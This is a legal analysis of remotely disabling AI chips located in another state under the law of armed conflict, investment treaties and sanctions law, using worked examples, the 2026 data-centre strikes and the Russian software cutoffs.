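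The permanent members may be unwilling to accept such a clause. Resolution 2231 targeted one country without a veto, but a general clause could be used against the United States or China. If the United States gave notice against China, China could not use its veto to stop the order. Keeping the order suspended would require a resolution with nine votes, which the United States could veto. Each country would gain the same power over the other, which might appeal to them if they feared each other's AI programmes enough. Otherwise they would probably exempt themselves, and the clause would bind only weaker states.

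A disputed snapback would also work differently against chips. Sanctions on Iran depend on many governments to enforce them, so Russia and China can weaken them by refusing to take part. A shutdown of B's chips needs only enough key holders to withhold their signatures, so it could succeed even if most other states thought the notice invalid. If a court later agreed with those states, A would have acted without the Council's authority and would need another excuse for any obligation it had broken.

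## Disabling data centres during an armed conflict

If State A and State B go to war, the law of armed conflict (also called international humanitarian law) also governs what A may do to the chips in B. This law limits how states fight. It binds both sides equally, whoever started the war, so a shutdown that complies with it could still be part of an unlawful war.

These rules apply only once an armed conflict exists. According to Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, a conflict between states begins when one engages in hostilities with another. The Tallinn Manual 2.0 accepts that hostilities can consist entirely of cyber operations, so a shutdown could in principle start an armed conflict. It probably would if A's command wrecked B's power grid and killed people, but this is much less likely if the chips merely stopped. No government publicly treated even the Stuxnet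 sabotage as the start of a war. The rest of this section assumes that A and B are already fighting.

### Whether stopping a chip is an attack

Most of the rules that protect civilians apply to "attacks". Article 49 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, defines these as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence". The term is distinct from "armed attack" and covers even a single shell fired in the fifth year of a war.

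Under Rule 92 of the Tallinn Manual, a cyber operation is an attack if one can reasonably expect it to injure or kill people or to damage or destroy objects, even if the method is not violent. Governments broadly accept this, but they disagree about whether an operation that leaves a machine intact but useless is an attack.

As with sovereignty, the manual's experts disagreed about whether loss of function counts as damage. Some thought it never did, and a few thought it always did. The majority counted it only if the repair required new physical components or, for some of them, reinstalling the operating system. A short pause of B's chips would not meet the majority's test, but a permanent software lock might.

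The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes respect for this law, takes a broader view. CCDCOE's *Attack (international humanitarian law)* quotes the ICRC's position that any operation "designed to disable a computer or a computer network" is an attack, whatever means it uses. The same page collects many of the government positions below.

| Government | Does disabling a machine without physical damage count? | A command that pauses B's chips |
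|---|---|---|
| Israel, Denmark | No, unless physical harm is likely to follow | Not an attack by itself |
| Britain, Australia | Only if it is comparable to a conventional attack | Probably not |
| New Zealand | Yes, if the loss of function is equivalent to what a conventional attack causes | Perhaps, if the pause becomes permanent |
| France | Yes, even temporarily, if the victim must act to restore the system | Probably an attack |
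| Germany | Yes, harmful effects on electronic systems are enough | An attack |
| Costa Rica | Yes, even if the effect is temporary and reversible | An attack |
| Ireland, Colombia, Slovenia | Yes, loss of function can be enough | Probably an attack |
| United States | Undecided; it looks at the nature and scope of the effects | No clear answer |

Costa Rica gives the example of ransomware, which is the closest match to a chip lock because both leave the machine intact and let only the holder of a key restore it.

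Biggio and Kastelic (2026), in *International Humanitarian Law and Cyber Operations*, found 24 states that had mentioned the notion of attack in their published positions. They classed 12 as taking a broad view of it, six as taking a narrow view and six as undecided. The broad group includes Colombia and Slovenia, which both published positions in 2025. Some of this sorting is a matter of judgement, since they put New Zealand in the narrow group and CCDCOE puts it in the broad one. Most states have not stated a view on the question. On 1 April 2026, the ICRC and four governments published a draft document meant to build a shared understanding, which they planned to finish by the end of the year (Zhou, 2026, *Upholding IHL protections against the risks of ICT activities in armed conflict*).

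Israel argues that electronic warfare, economic sanctions and the seizure of property have never counted as attacks. Ireland objects that a narrow reading of "attack" might leave a state free to disable a civilian banking or electricity network that it could not lawfully bomb. Ireland has the better argument about a disabling command, because the treaty's definition of a military objective lists "neutralization" beside destruction and capture, which suggests that its drafters were not thinking only of physical damage. Israel's argument is stronger when a licence lapses, because states at war usually stop trading with the enemy and nobody calls that an attack.

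On either reading, a shutdown is an attack if A can foresee that it will cause deaths. Denmark, for example, accepts that disabling a military air traffic control system is an attack if people will foreseeably die. The same applies if A knows that patients will die when a hospital's computers stop.

### When chips are a military objective

A state may direct an attack only at a military objective. Under Article 52 of Additional Protocol I, an object qualifies if it makes "an effective contribution to military action" by its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying, capturing or neutralizing it offers a definite military advantage at the time. Iran, Israel and the United States have not joined the Protocol, but customary international law binds them to the same test.

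Chips that process intelligence or help select targets would meet the test for a military objective, but chips that trained a military model last year and now do civilian work would not. The safety concerns behind an AI treaty do not satisfy the test either. Stopping a company in state B from training a dangerous civilian model may make state A safer, but it gives A no military advantage over B's forces.

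Lawyers disagree about how much evidence of military use A needs before disabling a data centre. Just Security reports the prevailing view that an attacker must treat an object as civilian in case of doubt, and adds that a company's contract with the armed forces does not make all its data centres targets. Lieber Institute's *Dual-Purpose Objects* (2026) would allow attacks on more objects, because it argues that a contract for military use, or even a computer's exceptional power, may show that the armed forces will use the computer later. Applied loosely, this argument would make almost any large cluster of AI chips a target, though the article warns against presuming so.

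The sources also disagree about spare capacity. If B's army can move its work elsewhere, the Lieber Institute article suggests that stopping one set of chips may offer no definite advantage. *Clouds of war* (2026), from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, would ignore spare capacity when applying the test. Just Security's approach seems the most practical. It holds that the advantage still exists but is smaller, and therefore justifies less harm to civilians.

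### A cluster that is one-tenth military

Suppose B's armed forces rent 3,000 of the cloud company's 30,000 chips to find targets in drone footage. The hospital uses 500, and businesses use the other 26,500.

The law has no separate category for objects with both military and civilian uses. Once the army's use of a shared data centre meets the Article 52 test, the whole centre can become a military objective. The United States and Israel then do not count damage to its civilian parts separately, at least if an attacker cannot hit one part without the rest. The ICRC would count that damage, and this difference could decide whether a missile strike is lawful.

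It should matter less for a lock. A can withhold licences for 3,000 chips and leave 27,000 running. The American and Israeli argument depends on an object that nobody can divide, and a cluster with selective locks is not one. Over 30 days, switching off the whole cluster would cost civilians:

27,000 chips × 30 days = 810,000 chip-days

The army would lose 90,000 chip-days, a ninth of what civilians would lose. If only the army's tenth of the chips were switched off, it would lose the same 90,000 chip-days, with no direct loss to civilians.

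A might object that the cloud company would move the army's work to other chips. Civilians would then lose 3,000 of their 27,000 chips, or about 11% of their computing, and A would gain little. The objection could justify a wider shutdown if A had evidence that the army's work would move. A would still have to weigh the harm to civilians, and it would have little reason to stop the hospital's 500 chips.

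The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian deaths, injuries and damage would be excessive compared with the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Under the approach Just Security describes, A must count deaths caused by the loss of medical services but need not count inconvenience. Losing access to a bank account would count only if it led to physical harm such as severe hunger. It is unsettled whether loss of function can count by itself. ICRC's *Preventing ICT Threats to Civilian Populations in Times of Armed Conflict* (2026) asks attackers to consider all foreseeable harm to people who rely on the infrastructure for essential services. Chip-days are therefore a poor measure of the harm, because the hospital's 500 chips could matter more than the 26,500 that businesses use.

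### How a selective lock changes the duty of precaution

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires an attacker to take all feasible precautions to avoid or minimize harm to civilians, including in its choice of weapons and methods. Which precautions are feasible depends on the weapons the attacker has. A state with only drones cannot spare the server next to its target, since fire spreads through the building. A state that can remotely lock selected chips can spare that server, so it would struggle to justify bombing the data centre or switching off every chip. Moffet and Travers, in *AWS in the Cross-Hairs*, cite Rule 112 of the Tallinn Manual for the similar point that a cyber attack on a mostly civilian data centre would be indiscriminate if the attacker could have aimed only at the military servers.

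To use such a lock properly, A must know which chips the army is using. A licence identifies a chip but not the customer using it, and cloud companies constantly move work between machines. Article 57 requires A to do everything feasible to verify its target, so A would need fresh intelligence before each shutdown. If the army's work ran in small pieces across all 30,000 chips, there would be no separate tenth of the chips to switch off.

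An attacker must also cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes clear that the target is civilian or the harm excessive. Because A can reverse a pause on chips, unlike a missile strike, it should keep checking the effects and restore the hospital's chips as soon as it learns of a mistake. Article 57 also calls for a warning when an attack may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit one. A might have good reason not to warn, because the army could use the time to move its work elsewhere.

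The law does not generally require a state to acquire the most precise weapon before a war. State A would not break any rule by having a lock that could only stop whole clusters, but it could lawfully use that lock less often than a more precise one.

B, too, must take feasible steps to protect its civilians from the effects of attacks, such as keeping military work on separate machines. Just Security gives the example of South Korea, which built a dedicated data centre for its armed forces. When North Korea attacked the centre in 2017, civilian services were unaffected.

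### The 2026 strikes on data centres

The American and Israeli attack on Iran in February 2026 led to the first known deliberate strikes on commercial data centres in wartime. On 1 March, Iranian drones hit two Amazon sites in the United Arab Emirates. A nearby strike also damaged a third site, in Bahrain, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026).

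Amazon divides each cloud region into zones so that one can take over when another fails. Abuwasel (2026) reports in *The Legal and Policy Fallout from Data Center Strikes* that the strikes impaired two of Amazon's three zones in the Emirates and one in Bahrain. People in the Emirates lost access to banking and food-delivery apps, and Amazon's sites there were still not working normally on 11 March. Further strikes hit Amazon's facilities in Bahrain in March and April. SMEX, a Lebanese digital rights group, reported Amazon's estimate that full restoration would probably take months.

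Iran said that the centres supported its enemies' military and intelligence work, but no public evidence shows this. The US military uses Amazon's cloud, though its rules generally require it to keep its data on American territory or bases. Iranian state television also said that the strikes were meant "to identify the role of these centres". This is no defence, because an attacker must establish a site's role before attacking it.

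Just Security and ICT4Peace's *Bombing Clouds* (2026) accept that data centres can be lawful targets but find too little public information to say that these were. But in Euronews' *Data centres are the new target in modern warfare during Iran war* (2026), Vincent Boulanin, a researcher on military AI, says the target was very likely purely civilian and the strike therefore unlawful. Moffet and Travers call the attacks likely war crimes. On the public record, the strikes look unlawful, because an attacker who has real doubt about a target must treat it as civilian. That could change if Iran produced evidence it had when it attacked.

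Moffet and Travers also report that American and Israeli forces bombed at least two data centres in Tehran on 5 March. They thought the strikes risked being indiscriminate but found too little information to judge them.

In October 2026 Ukrainian drones hit three of the six Russian data centres of Yandex, an internet company. *Ukraine strikes third Yandex data center, disrupting digital services across Russia* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the three have a combined capacity of about 115 megawatts, slightly more than the chips in the running example would draw. Two of them house supercomputers, including some that Yandex uses to train AI models. President Zelensky described the strikes as a response to Russian attacks on Ukrainian data centres. But both countries are parties to the Protocol, and Article 52 forbids reprisals against civilian objects, so retaliation does not make the sites lawful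 targets. Ukraine would need to show that they contributed to Russia's military action.

### What still protects civilians if a shutdown is not an attack

On the narrow reading, A could pause civilian chips in B without applying the proportionality rules if it expected no physical harm. It would still have to take the "constant care" to spare civilians that Article 57 requires in all military operations. Biggio and Kastelic say this duty applies even to operations that fall short of an attack, but the duty is too vague to give a commander a clear limit.

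Special protections are more useful to B. Armed forces must respect and protect medical services at all times, so A could not justify switching off the hospital's records system by arguing that no chip had broken. Article 54 forbids a state to "attack, destroy, remove or render useless" things that civilians need to survive, such as drinking water installations, in order to deny them to civilians. A lock that disabled a water plant's computers could render the plant useless without damaging it. The United States also accepts that an operation short of an attack must be consistent with military necessity.

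### Neutral vendors and licence holders

A, which holds the key, might instead be neutral in a war between B and State D. Under the 1907 Hague Convention on neutrality in land warfare, a neutral state need not stop its companies from selling military supplies to either side, but any restrictions it imposes must apply to both. A would depart from this rule if it stopped licences only for B's army. Some governments, including the United States, hold that a neutral state may favour the victim of aggression, so A could defend its choice if B had started the war. A disabling command, which could draw A into the conflict, would be harder to defend.

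A private vendor has no duty of impartiality. In autumn 2025 Microsoft cut off an Israeli military intelligence unit's access to some of its cloud services, and this did not make the company a party to a war. A vendor's staff could face more risk if they acted for one side. The ICRC considers technology workers civilians, who are protected from attack unless they take a direct part in hostilities. An engineer who disabled B's 3,000 military chips at D's request, in the middle of a battle, might be taking a direct part. The usual test is whether the act directly harms one side's military operations in support of its enemy, so a shutdown could meet it without causing physical damage.

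State C's neutrality would not protect its cloud company's chips in B. If B's army uses them, D may treat them as it would any other military objective there. The army's computing may also take place outside B. UNIDIR warns that armies can rely on data centres in neutral countries, which could tempt their enemies to strike there. If a neutral vendor could stop the army's work remotely, D would have a reason to ask for a shutdown before considering a strike.

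## Claims by the owners of disabled chips

In the running example, private companies own 70,000 of the 100,000 chips in State B, but most of the rules that State A might have broken protect governments. If A paid B compensation for an unlawful shutdown, B might not pass the money on to the companies. Investment treaties let companies sue a foreign government directly, but a claim against A would require the chips to be in A, and they are in B.

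States make investment treaties "with the aim of promoting and protecting cross-border investment", in the words of the Supreme Court of Sweden's *An arbitral tribunal has been deemed competent*. Most are between two states. A company from one state can sue the other over an investment it has made there, usually before three arbitrators instead of the host state's courts. The host state typically promises not to expropriate the investment without compensation, to treat it fairly and equitably, and not to favour local competitors. If it breaks one of these promises, the arbitrators can order it to pay damages.

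### Chips in the wrong country

In May 2003 the United States closed its border to Canadian cattle after Canada found a cow with mad cow disease. More than 100 Canadian cattle producers sued under the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA). Their ranches and herds were in Canada, but they argued that the two countries had a single cattle market, so they should count as investors in it. In *Canadian Cattlemen v. United States* (2008), the tribunal dismissed the case, holding that NAFTA's investment chapter protected only investors who had invested, or were trying to invest, in the state they were suing.

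A year earlier, another NAFTA tribunal had rejected a claim by Texan irrigation districts that Mexico had withheld river water they were owed. The harm had crossed the border, but the districts' investments were all in Texas. Disabled chips raise the same problem, because a treaty between A and C protects what C's companies have invested in A, but the cloud company's chips are in B.

The Crimea cases are the main exception. Chambers' *International investment law and the EU's economic sanctions on Russia* notes that several Ukrainian companies brought successful claims against Russia after it annexed the peninsula in 2014. They relied on a 1998 treaty between Russia and Ukraine. Ukraine and most other governments regard Crimea as Ukrainian, but the tribunals accepted that the treaty covered the companies' property there because Russia controlled the peninsula and claimed it as its own. In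 2023 one tribunal awarded the Ukrainian energy company Naftogaz $5 billion.

A chip owner would probably fail if it argued that A controls the chips as completely as Russia controls Crimea. Russia runs the courts, police and land registry in Crimea, whereas A controls only some machines in B. To accept the argument, a tribunal would have to read "territory" to include anything a state can switch off. Negotiators could instead write into the AI treaty that owners may bring claims against whichever state disables their chips, wherever the chips are.

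The table shows where this leaves the three owners.

| Owner | Treaty claim against A | Treaty claim against B |
|---|---|---|
| B's government (30,000 chips) | No: the chips are not in A, and these treaties mainly serve private investors | No: it cannot sue itself |
| B's company (40,000 chips) | No: it invested at home | No: the treaties protect foreign investors |
| C's cloud company (30,000 chips) | Probably not: it invested in B | Possible if B and C have a treaty, but only over B's own conduct |

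The cloud company could therefore sue B, even though B did not switch off the chips. It might argue that B caused the shutdown by leaving the AI treaty, or that B broke the promise, common in investment treaties, to give investments "full protection and security". Neither argument is strong. B was entitled to leave, and the company knew about the locks when it bought the chips. The promise of protection normally requires only reasonable care, and B could hardly make a foreign regulator sign licences.

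The company would have a better claim if B had interfered directly. For example, B might forbid data centres to send chip identification numbers to A's regulator. The company could not then apply for new licences, and its chips would stop working because of B's order. B might also seize the chips to try to remove the locks, which would clearly be expropriation. But if A had already shut the chips down, B could argue that the 30,000 processors were useless when it took them and that it owed very little for them.

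### Whether a chip is an investment

Most investment treaties cover "every kind of asset", which should easily include a chip in a working data centre. In *Karkey v. Pakistan* (2017), discussed in Wolters Kluwer's *A Crash Foretold?*, a tribunal applied a treaty's clause on moving investments abroad to ships that Pakistan had detained, because the treaty defined investments to include movable property. A cloud company that rents out chips has a similar business to a Swedish company that rented out rooms and offices on a ship moored in Riga. The Swedish company lost the ship and won $2.5 million from Latvia in 2000, according to *Sweden*, a list of cases from the United Nations trade and development agency (UNCTAD).

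Many tribunals also ask whether the investor committed money for some time and took a risk. Buying $940 million of chips and running them for years would pass this test. A single week-long licence probably would not, but tribunals usually look at the business as a whole.

A long licence contract might help the cloud company with the territorial problem. If it had paid the vendor in advance for ten years of licences, it could argue that its right to them was an investment in A, where the vendor would perform the contract. A tribunal accepted a loosely similar argument in 2011, when it held that Italians who had bought Argentine government bonds had invested in Argentina because their money ended up there. But the cloud company's payment looks more like payment for an ordinary export, and customers do not usually become investors in the seller's country.

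### Taking, pausing and regulating

If a tribunal did have jurisdiction, the owner would still have to show that the state broke one of its promises. Expropriation can be direct or indirect. White & Case's *National security implications in ISDS vis-à-vis AI regulation* gives the seizure of local servers as an example of direct expropriation. In indirect expropriation, the state leaves the investor as owner but destroys the investment's value, as a chip lock does. According to Wolters Kluwer, the usual test is whether the state's interference has caused a "substantial deprivation" of the investor's rights.

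A permanent lock would meet that test. Whether a pause would meet it depends on its length, and the cases do not set a clear limit. In 2000 a tribunal held that Canada had not expropriated an American waste company's business by closing the border to its trade for over a year, because the company had lost an opportunity only temporarily. In the same year another tribunal held that Egypt had expropriated two hotels that a state-owned company had occupied for nearly a year. A hotel can earn money for decades, but if a chip has a working life of five years, a one-year pause uses up a fifth of it. A tribunal should consider this, and a pause of two or three years could reasonably count as a taking.

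States also have police powers, which allow ordinary regulation in the public interest without compensation. In *Saluka v. Czech Republic* (2006), the Czech authorities had put a failing bank under forced administration, and its business had then passed to a competitor. The tribunal held that this was lawful regulation, not expropriation. It still found the treatment unfair, because the government had helped other large banks with their bad loans but not given this one comparable help. In *Philip Morris v. Uruguay* (2016), a tobacco company challenged rules that required health warnings on 80 per cent of each cigarette packet and allowed only one version of each brand. The company lost because Uruguay had adopted the rules in good faith to protect public health and they left the business with enough value.

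A safety rule that limited AI training for every company in a country could pass the same tests. B could therefore restrict what the cloud company trained without owing it compensation. It is much less clear that A could rely on police powers for chips in B, because the doctrine protects a state's right to regulate within its own territory.

A Danish case shows that a security measure can go further than regulation. In June 2026 a Copenhagen court ordered the Danish state to pay the telecoms company TDC NET $12 million for the forced removal of equipment made by the Chinese company Huawei (Xu, 2026, *Danish court orders state to pay telecoms firm US$12m for Huawei gear*). TDC NET is Danish, so it did not need an investment treaty to bring its claim. B's company could bring a similar domestic claim if B ordered it to scrap its locked chips, as long as B's law gives property comparable protection.

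A breach of fair and equitable treatment is often easier to prove than expropriation. White & Case list arbitrary, disproportionate and opaque measures as possible breaches. Investors also rely on the expectations they had when they invested, but this would be difficult for the buyer of a chip with an openly disclosed lock. A Wolters Kluwer article makes a similar point about Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker owned by the Chinese company Wingtech. In September 2025 the Dutch government used a 1952 emergency law to give itself the power to block Nexperia's decisions. The article argues that an investor could have foreseen this, because the law was already in force when Wingtech invested. It considers a claim of unfair treatment possible but doubts that the Dutch conduct was bad enough for the claim to succeed. It also doubts that an expropriation claim would succeed, because the government had not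 yet blocked any decision.

In October 2025, Wingtech gave notice of a dispute under the treaty between China and the Netherlands. The notice started a six-month period for settlement talks. Wingtech puts the damage at more than $8 billion, but legal experts consider full compensation unlikely (Techzine, *Wingtech demands billions from the Dutch due to Nexperia interference*).

### Security as a defence

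Some treaties let a state protect its "essential security interests" even if this harms investors. The wording of these clauses can decide a case, as India found when it faced claims under two treaties for cancelling one contract. In 2011 the government had the state-owned company Antrix end an agreement to lease satellite spectrum to a business called Devas. India said it needed the spectrum for military and other strategic purposes, according to the law firm Nishimura & Asahi (2023).

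The Mauritian shareholders of Devas sued under India's treaty with Mauritius, which allows action "directed to" the protection of essential security. According to White & Case, the tribunal attributed 60 per cent of the cancellation to security and reduced the damages. Deutsche Telekom, which had also invested in Devas, sued under India's treaty with Germany. That treaty allows restrictions only "to the extent necessary" for security, and the tribunal in that case rejected India's defence entirely.

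The 60 per cent approach would suit a data centre that armed forces and civilians share. If A could show that security required it to disable the 3,000 chips used by B's army, a tribunal might excuse the loss of those chips and still award the cloud company damages for its other 27,000. A lock that could disable chips selectively would make this division much easier than it was with spectrum.

Other treaties have no security clause. According to Wolters Kluwer, the treaty between China and the Netherlands has none, so the Dutch government would have to plead necessity under customary law, which has much stricter conditions. Tribunals can still defer to a state's judgement. White & Case cite a 2020 award in which the tribunal gave Canada considerable latitude over its decision, on security grounds, to stop a foreign investor from taking voting control of a telecoms company.

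The pending case of *Huawei v. Sweden* should provide more guidance. Sweden barred Huawei's equipment from its 5G networks and required operators to remove existing Huawei equipment from their older networks by 2025. Huawei is claiming 5.2 billion kronor (about $569 million) for unfair treatment, indirect expropriation and discrimination against a foreign company, according to UNCTAD. The tribunal heard the case from 25 November to 5 December 2024, according to *Procedural Order No. 8* (2024) from ICSID, the World Bank's arbitration centre. More than a year later, White & Case still described the proceedings as under way.

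A state might also argue that its act was a countermeasure against the investor's home state. Mexico used this argument to defend a tax on soft drinks made with corn syrup, which it said was a response to American breaches of NAFTA. Three tribunals ruled against Mexico between 2007 and 2009. One accepted that a countermeasure could in principle defeat an investor's claim, but found that the tax did not meet the conditions for one. The other two held that the investors had rights of their own, which US misconduct could not take away. The argument would not help A against the cloud company on either view, because State C has done nothing wrong.

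### What sanctions claims show

Russian investors are already testing how far investment treaties can limit a government's security policy. IISD's *Surge in Sanctions-Related Arbitration Claims Targeting Ukraine and Its Allies* (2026) reports at least 28 claims that sanctioned Russians or Russian companies had brought or threatened, worth about $62 billion in total. More than half of the cases challenging sanctions were filed in 2025. PowerShift's *Russian oligarchs sue over sanctions* describes the cases as at an early stage, so the total is a weak guide to what investors will win.

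The best-known claimant is Mikhail Fridman, a billionaire whom the European Union sanctioned in February 2022. In 2024 he claimed about €14 billion from Luxembourg for freezing his assets there. The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Mikhail Maratovich Fridman (Russian Federation, Israel) v. The Grand Duchy of Luxembourg* lists the case as pending, with Hong Kong as its legal seat. In July 2026 he also brought a claim against the Netherlands over the bankruptcy of his Amsterdam Trade Bank, according to NL Times' *Russian billionaire seeks damages from Netherlands over sanctions-driven bank collapse* (2026). In both cases, the property is in the state he is suing, an advantage that an owner of chips in B does not have against A.

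The EU took Fridman off its sanctions list on 22 September 2026, and Lëtzebuerger Journal reports in *Wen wollen Sie denn sonst verklagen?* that Luxembourg's part in the decision attracted attention. Pautsch argues in *Der Fall Fridman zeigt erneut die Macht des Geldes über Politik* that the case shows how easily investors can use these treaties to blackmail states. The timing alone does not prove that the claim caused the delisting, but a claim for almost half of the Luxembourg government's annual spending gives the government a strong reason to settle, whatever the legal merits.

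In July 2025 the EU adopted rules to protect its member states from such claims. Freshfields' *Expanding the Legal Toolkit* (2025) describes three main provisions. Member states must not recognise or enforce awards in cases about the Russia sanctions, they must resist enforcement elsewhere, and they may sue the claimants or their owners in EU courts for damages and legal costs. DLA Piper (2025) notes an exception for orders from a member state's own courts or proceedings.

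These rules do not stop a tribunal in Hong Kong from making an award, and they do not bind courts outside the EU. Freshfields therefore considers the right to recover money the most important practical change, though it works only if the claimant or its owners have assets in the EU. A and its allies could adopt similar rules for claims over AI chips. That would make an award against A harder to collect, but A would still owe the money under international law.

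### What the chips are worth

A tribunal that found a breach would try to put the owners in the position they would have been in without it. For a permanent shutdown, it could start from the cost of new chips, about $3.1 billion for all 100,000.

For a six-month pause, lost rental income is a better measure. Rental prices vary widely between contracts and change quickly, so $2.50 per chip per hour is an assumption here, as is a usage rate of 70 per cent. Six months is 4,380 hours:

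100,000 chips × 4,380 hours × 70% × $2.50 ≈ $767 million

The chips draw about 1 kilowatt each, so at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour the owners would also save about $25 million on electricity, leaving a loss of roughly $740 million. Every extra dollar on the hourly price would add about $307 million to the loss.

| Owner | Replacing the chips | Six months' lost rental |
|---|---|---|
| B's government | $940 million | $220 million |
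| B's company | $1.25 billion | $300 million |
| C's cloud company | $940 million | $220 million |
| All three | $3.1 billion | $740 million |

Only the cloud company rents out its chips. For the other two owners, the last column is a rough estimate of the cost of renting computing power elsewhere.

On these figures, lost rental would exceed the cost of new chips after about 25 months. Owners could not wait and claim the larger sum, because tribunals expect claimants to limit their losses where they reasonably can. Owners might be unable to do so if A or its allies controlled every supplier of replacements. They also could not claim both the full price of a chip and all the rent it would have earned, since a buyer pays that price to earn the rent.

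A would have two good arguments for paying less. It could argue that the chips were worth less than new ones, because they were used and because buyers would pay less for a chip that another government can stop. If the chips were two years into a five-year life, 60 per cent of the replacement cost, or about $1.9 billion, would be closer to their value. If A never had a duty to renew the licences, it could also argue that a disabling command deprived the owners only of the unused time on their current licences, an average of 3.4 days. On the same assumptions, that time is worth about $14 million in rent for all 100,000 chips.

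### Claims outside investment treaties

All three owners could sue the vendor for breach of contract, and the location of the chips matters less for this claim. The result would depend mainly on the terms of sale. Vendors commonly limit their liability, often to the price the customer paid, and reserve the right to comply with export laws. A vendor that obeyed an order from A would also argue that the order made performance unlawful. The owners would have a better case if the vendor disabled the chips on its own initiative and the contract did not permit this.

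Contract claims can be worth more than treaty claims. In 2015 a commercial tribunal ordered Antrix to pay Devas $562.5 million over the cancelled spectrum deal, far more than either group of foreign investors later won from India in treaty claims. But a company that wins a contract claim against a foreign business still depends on national courts. An Indian court set the Devas award aside in 2022, after India's Supreme Court had found that Devas was set up for fraud.

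B could also give its companies a new right to sue at home, as China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law and Russian law after 2022 do. In May 2026 Wingtech used the Chinese law to sue Nexperia and three of its Dutch executives in Guangdong, according to Orrick's *China’s Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law in Action* (2026). Wingtech wants 8 billion yuan (about $1.2 billion) and control of Nexperia. Yicai Global's *China’s Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs in Nexperia Control* reports that the Chinese court froze 2.1 billion yuan of assets, and that in November an Amsterdam court told Wingtech to withdraw its Chinese claims or face penalties of up to €300 million. A vendor with offices in both A and B could face contradictory orders like these.

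The owners might have a human-rights claim if A is a party to the European Convention on Human Rights, whose first protocol protects the property of companies as well as people. The European Court of Human Rights has treated withdrawing a business licence as an interference with property. The owners would first have to show that they were within A's jurisdiction even though their chips were in B. In 2023 the Court accepted a claim against Britain by two people living abroad, because British agencies had intercepted and searched their communications in Britain. An owner could similarly argue that A's regulator refused the licences in A. The Court has not extended this reasoning to property in another country, and a government that disabled dangerous chips for a short time could probably justify the interference anyway.

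The oldest remedy is diplomatic protection, in which a state takes up its national's claim against another state. C could do this for its cloud company, and B for its own company. A company's nationality normally depends on where it is incorporated. In the 1970 *Barcelona Traction* case, the International Court of Justice held that Belgium could not claim for Belgian shareholders in a Canadian company. C would face the same obstacle if its cloud company held the chips through a subsidiary incorporated in B.

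The owner must usually try A's courts first, unless they offer no reasonable prospect of redress. B would not have to wait for the owner to do so if it complained mainly about the violation of its own sovereignty. C's claim would rest on the harm to its company, and C would have to identify a rule of custom or a treaty that A broke by causing that harm. C would also need a court whose jurisdiction A had accepted.

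The cloud company cannot force C to act, and under traditional international law any compensation belongs to C, which may keep it. Governments often settle such claims together. After the Tehran embassy crisis, Iran and the United States set up a tribunal in 1981 that awarded American claimants more than $2 billion, paid largely from Iranian assets that the United States had frozen. If A held assets belonging to B, a similar settlement could pay the cloud company without anyone deciding where a disabled chip is legally located.

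## What followed in law when Western software was cut off in Russia

Russian companies have already tried some of the legal remedies that owners of disabled chips would have. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, Western companies stopped selling and supporting much of their software in Russia, and later closed many customers' cloud accounts. This is the largest real case of a country losing access to technology from a group of other countries. Up to 90 per cent of Russia's corporate and state customers had used Microsoft products, according to The Record's *Russians will no longer be able to access Microsoft cloud services*.

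### What stopped, and who decided

At first the companies mostly made their own decisions. Bruegel's *The decoupling of Russia* (2022) noted that, a month into the war, neither EU nor US sanctions explicitly covered software. Microsoft suspended new sales. SAP, a German maker of business software, also suspended new sales but kept servicing software it had already sold to customers such as the airline Aeroflot. Oracle suspended all its Russian operations. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the company was "working in lockstep" with the American, British and EU authorities, but coordinating with governments is different from acting on their instructions, so these early decisions were probably not acts of any state.

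Bruegel also explained why many vendors were slower to end support than sales. Refusing a new customer breaks no contract, but abandoning a customer who has already paid may lead to a lawsuit. It is safer to let the contract run out. Microsoft did something similar in August 2023, when it announced that it would stop renewing Russian companies' licences.

| Date | What stopped | Company choice or legal duty? |
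|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | New sales, and some vendors' support | Mostly company choice |
| August 2023 | Microsoft's licence renewals for Russian companies | Mostly company choice, though bank sanctions made payment difficult |
| 20 March 2024 | Last date for winding up contracts for business and design software | EU duty |
| 16 May 2024 | Microsoft's cloud services for companies, in stages | EU duty, at least in part |
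| September 2024 | American IT support and cloud services for similar software | US duty |
| 25 November 2025 | AI services and high-performance computing | EU duty |

The EU's software ban was part of its 12th package of sanctions, adopted on 18 December 2023. The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2023/2878* (2023) added Article 5n(2b) to the existing sanctions, under which nobody bound by EU law may "sell, supply, transfer, export, or provide, directly or indirectly" certain software to Russia's government or to any organisation established in Russia. The ban covers "software for the management of enterprises", such as accounting and logistics programs, and "software for industrial design and manufacture", such as computer-aided design.

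The regulation makes an exception for services needed in public health emergencies or to prevent serious harm to health and safety. A state that withheld chip licences could use similar wording to exempt hospitals.

According to the European Commission's *Software* (2024), the ban also covers updates and downloads from a cloud, and is meant to deprive Russian users of "the latest software development". The ban did not require vendors to disable programs already installed on Russian computers. That limit made little difference to cloud customers, because their programs run on the vendor's machines and become unavailable when the vendor closes the account.

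Microsoft warned its Russian customers that they would lose cloud services on 20 March 2024, then postponed the cutoff. The shutdowns began on the evening of 16 May and did not affect individual users, according to The Moscow Times' *Microsoft Blocks Russian Corporate Clients From Cloud Services, Vendor Says* (2024). Microsoft reportedly gave its distributor Softline a list of affected products that included OneDrive, which stores files, and PowerShell, a tool for automating tasks. Neither fits easily into the EU's two categories, so Microsoft may have gone further than the law required, as it probably did with Nayara in India.

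The US ban on IT support and cloud services for similar software came later. Cleary Trade Watch's *U.S., UK and EU Sanctions Alignment* (2024) dates it to 12 September 2024, with export controls following four days later. The EU measure closest to AI chips came in October 2025. According to CM Trade Law's *EU Adopts 19th Sanctions Package Against Russia* (2025), it bars Russia's government and companies from EU services that give access to AI models, to platforms for training them, and to computing on graphics processors. Like the American rule of November 2026, it restricts access to computing, but it does not stop any chip in Russia from working.

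### Refunds for prepaid support

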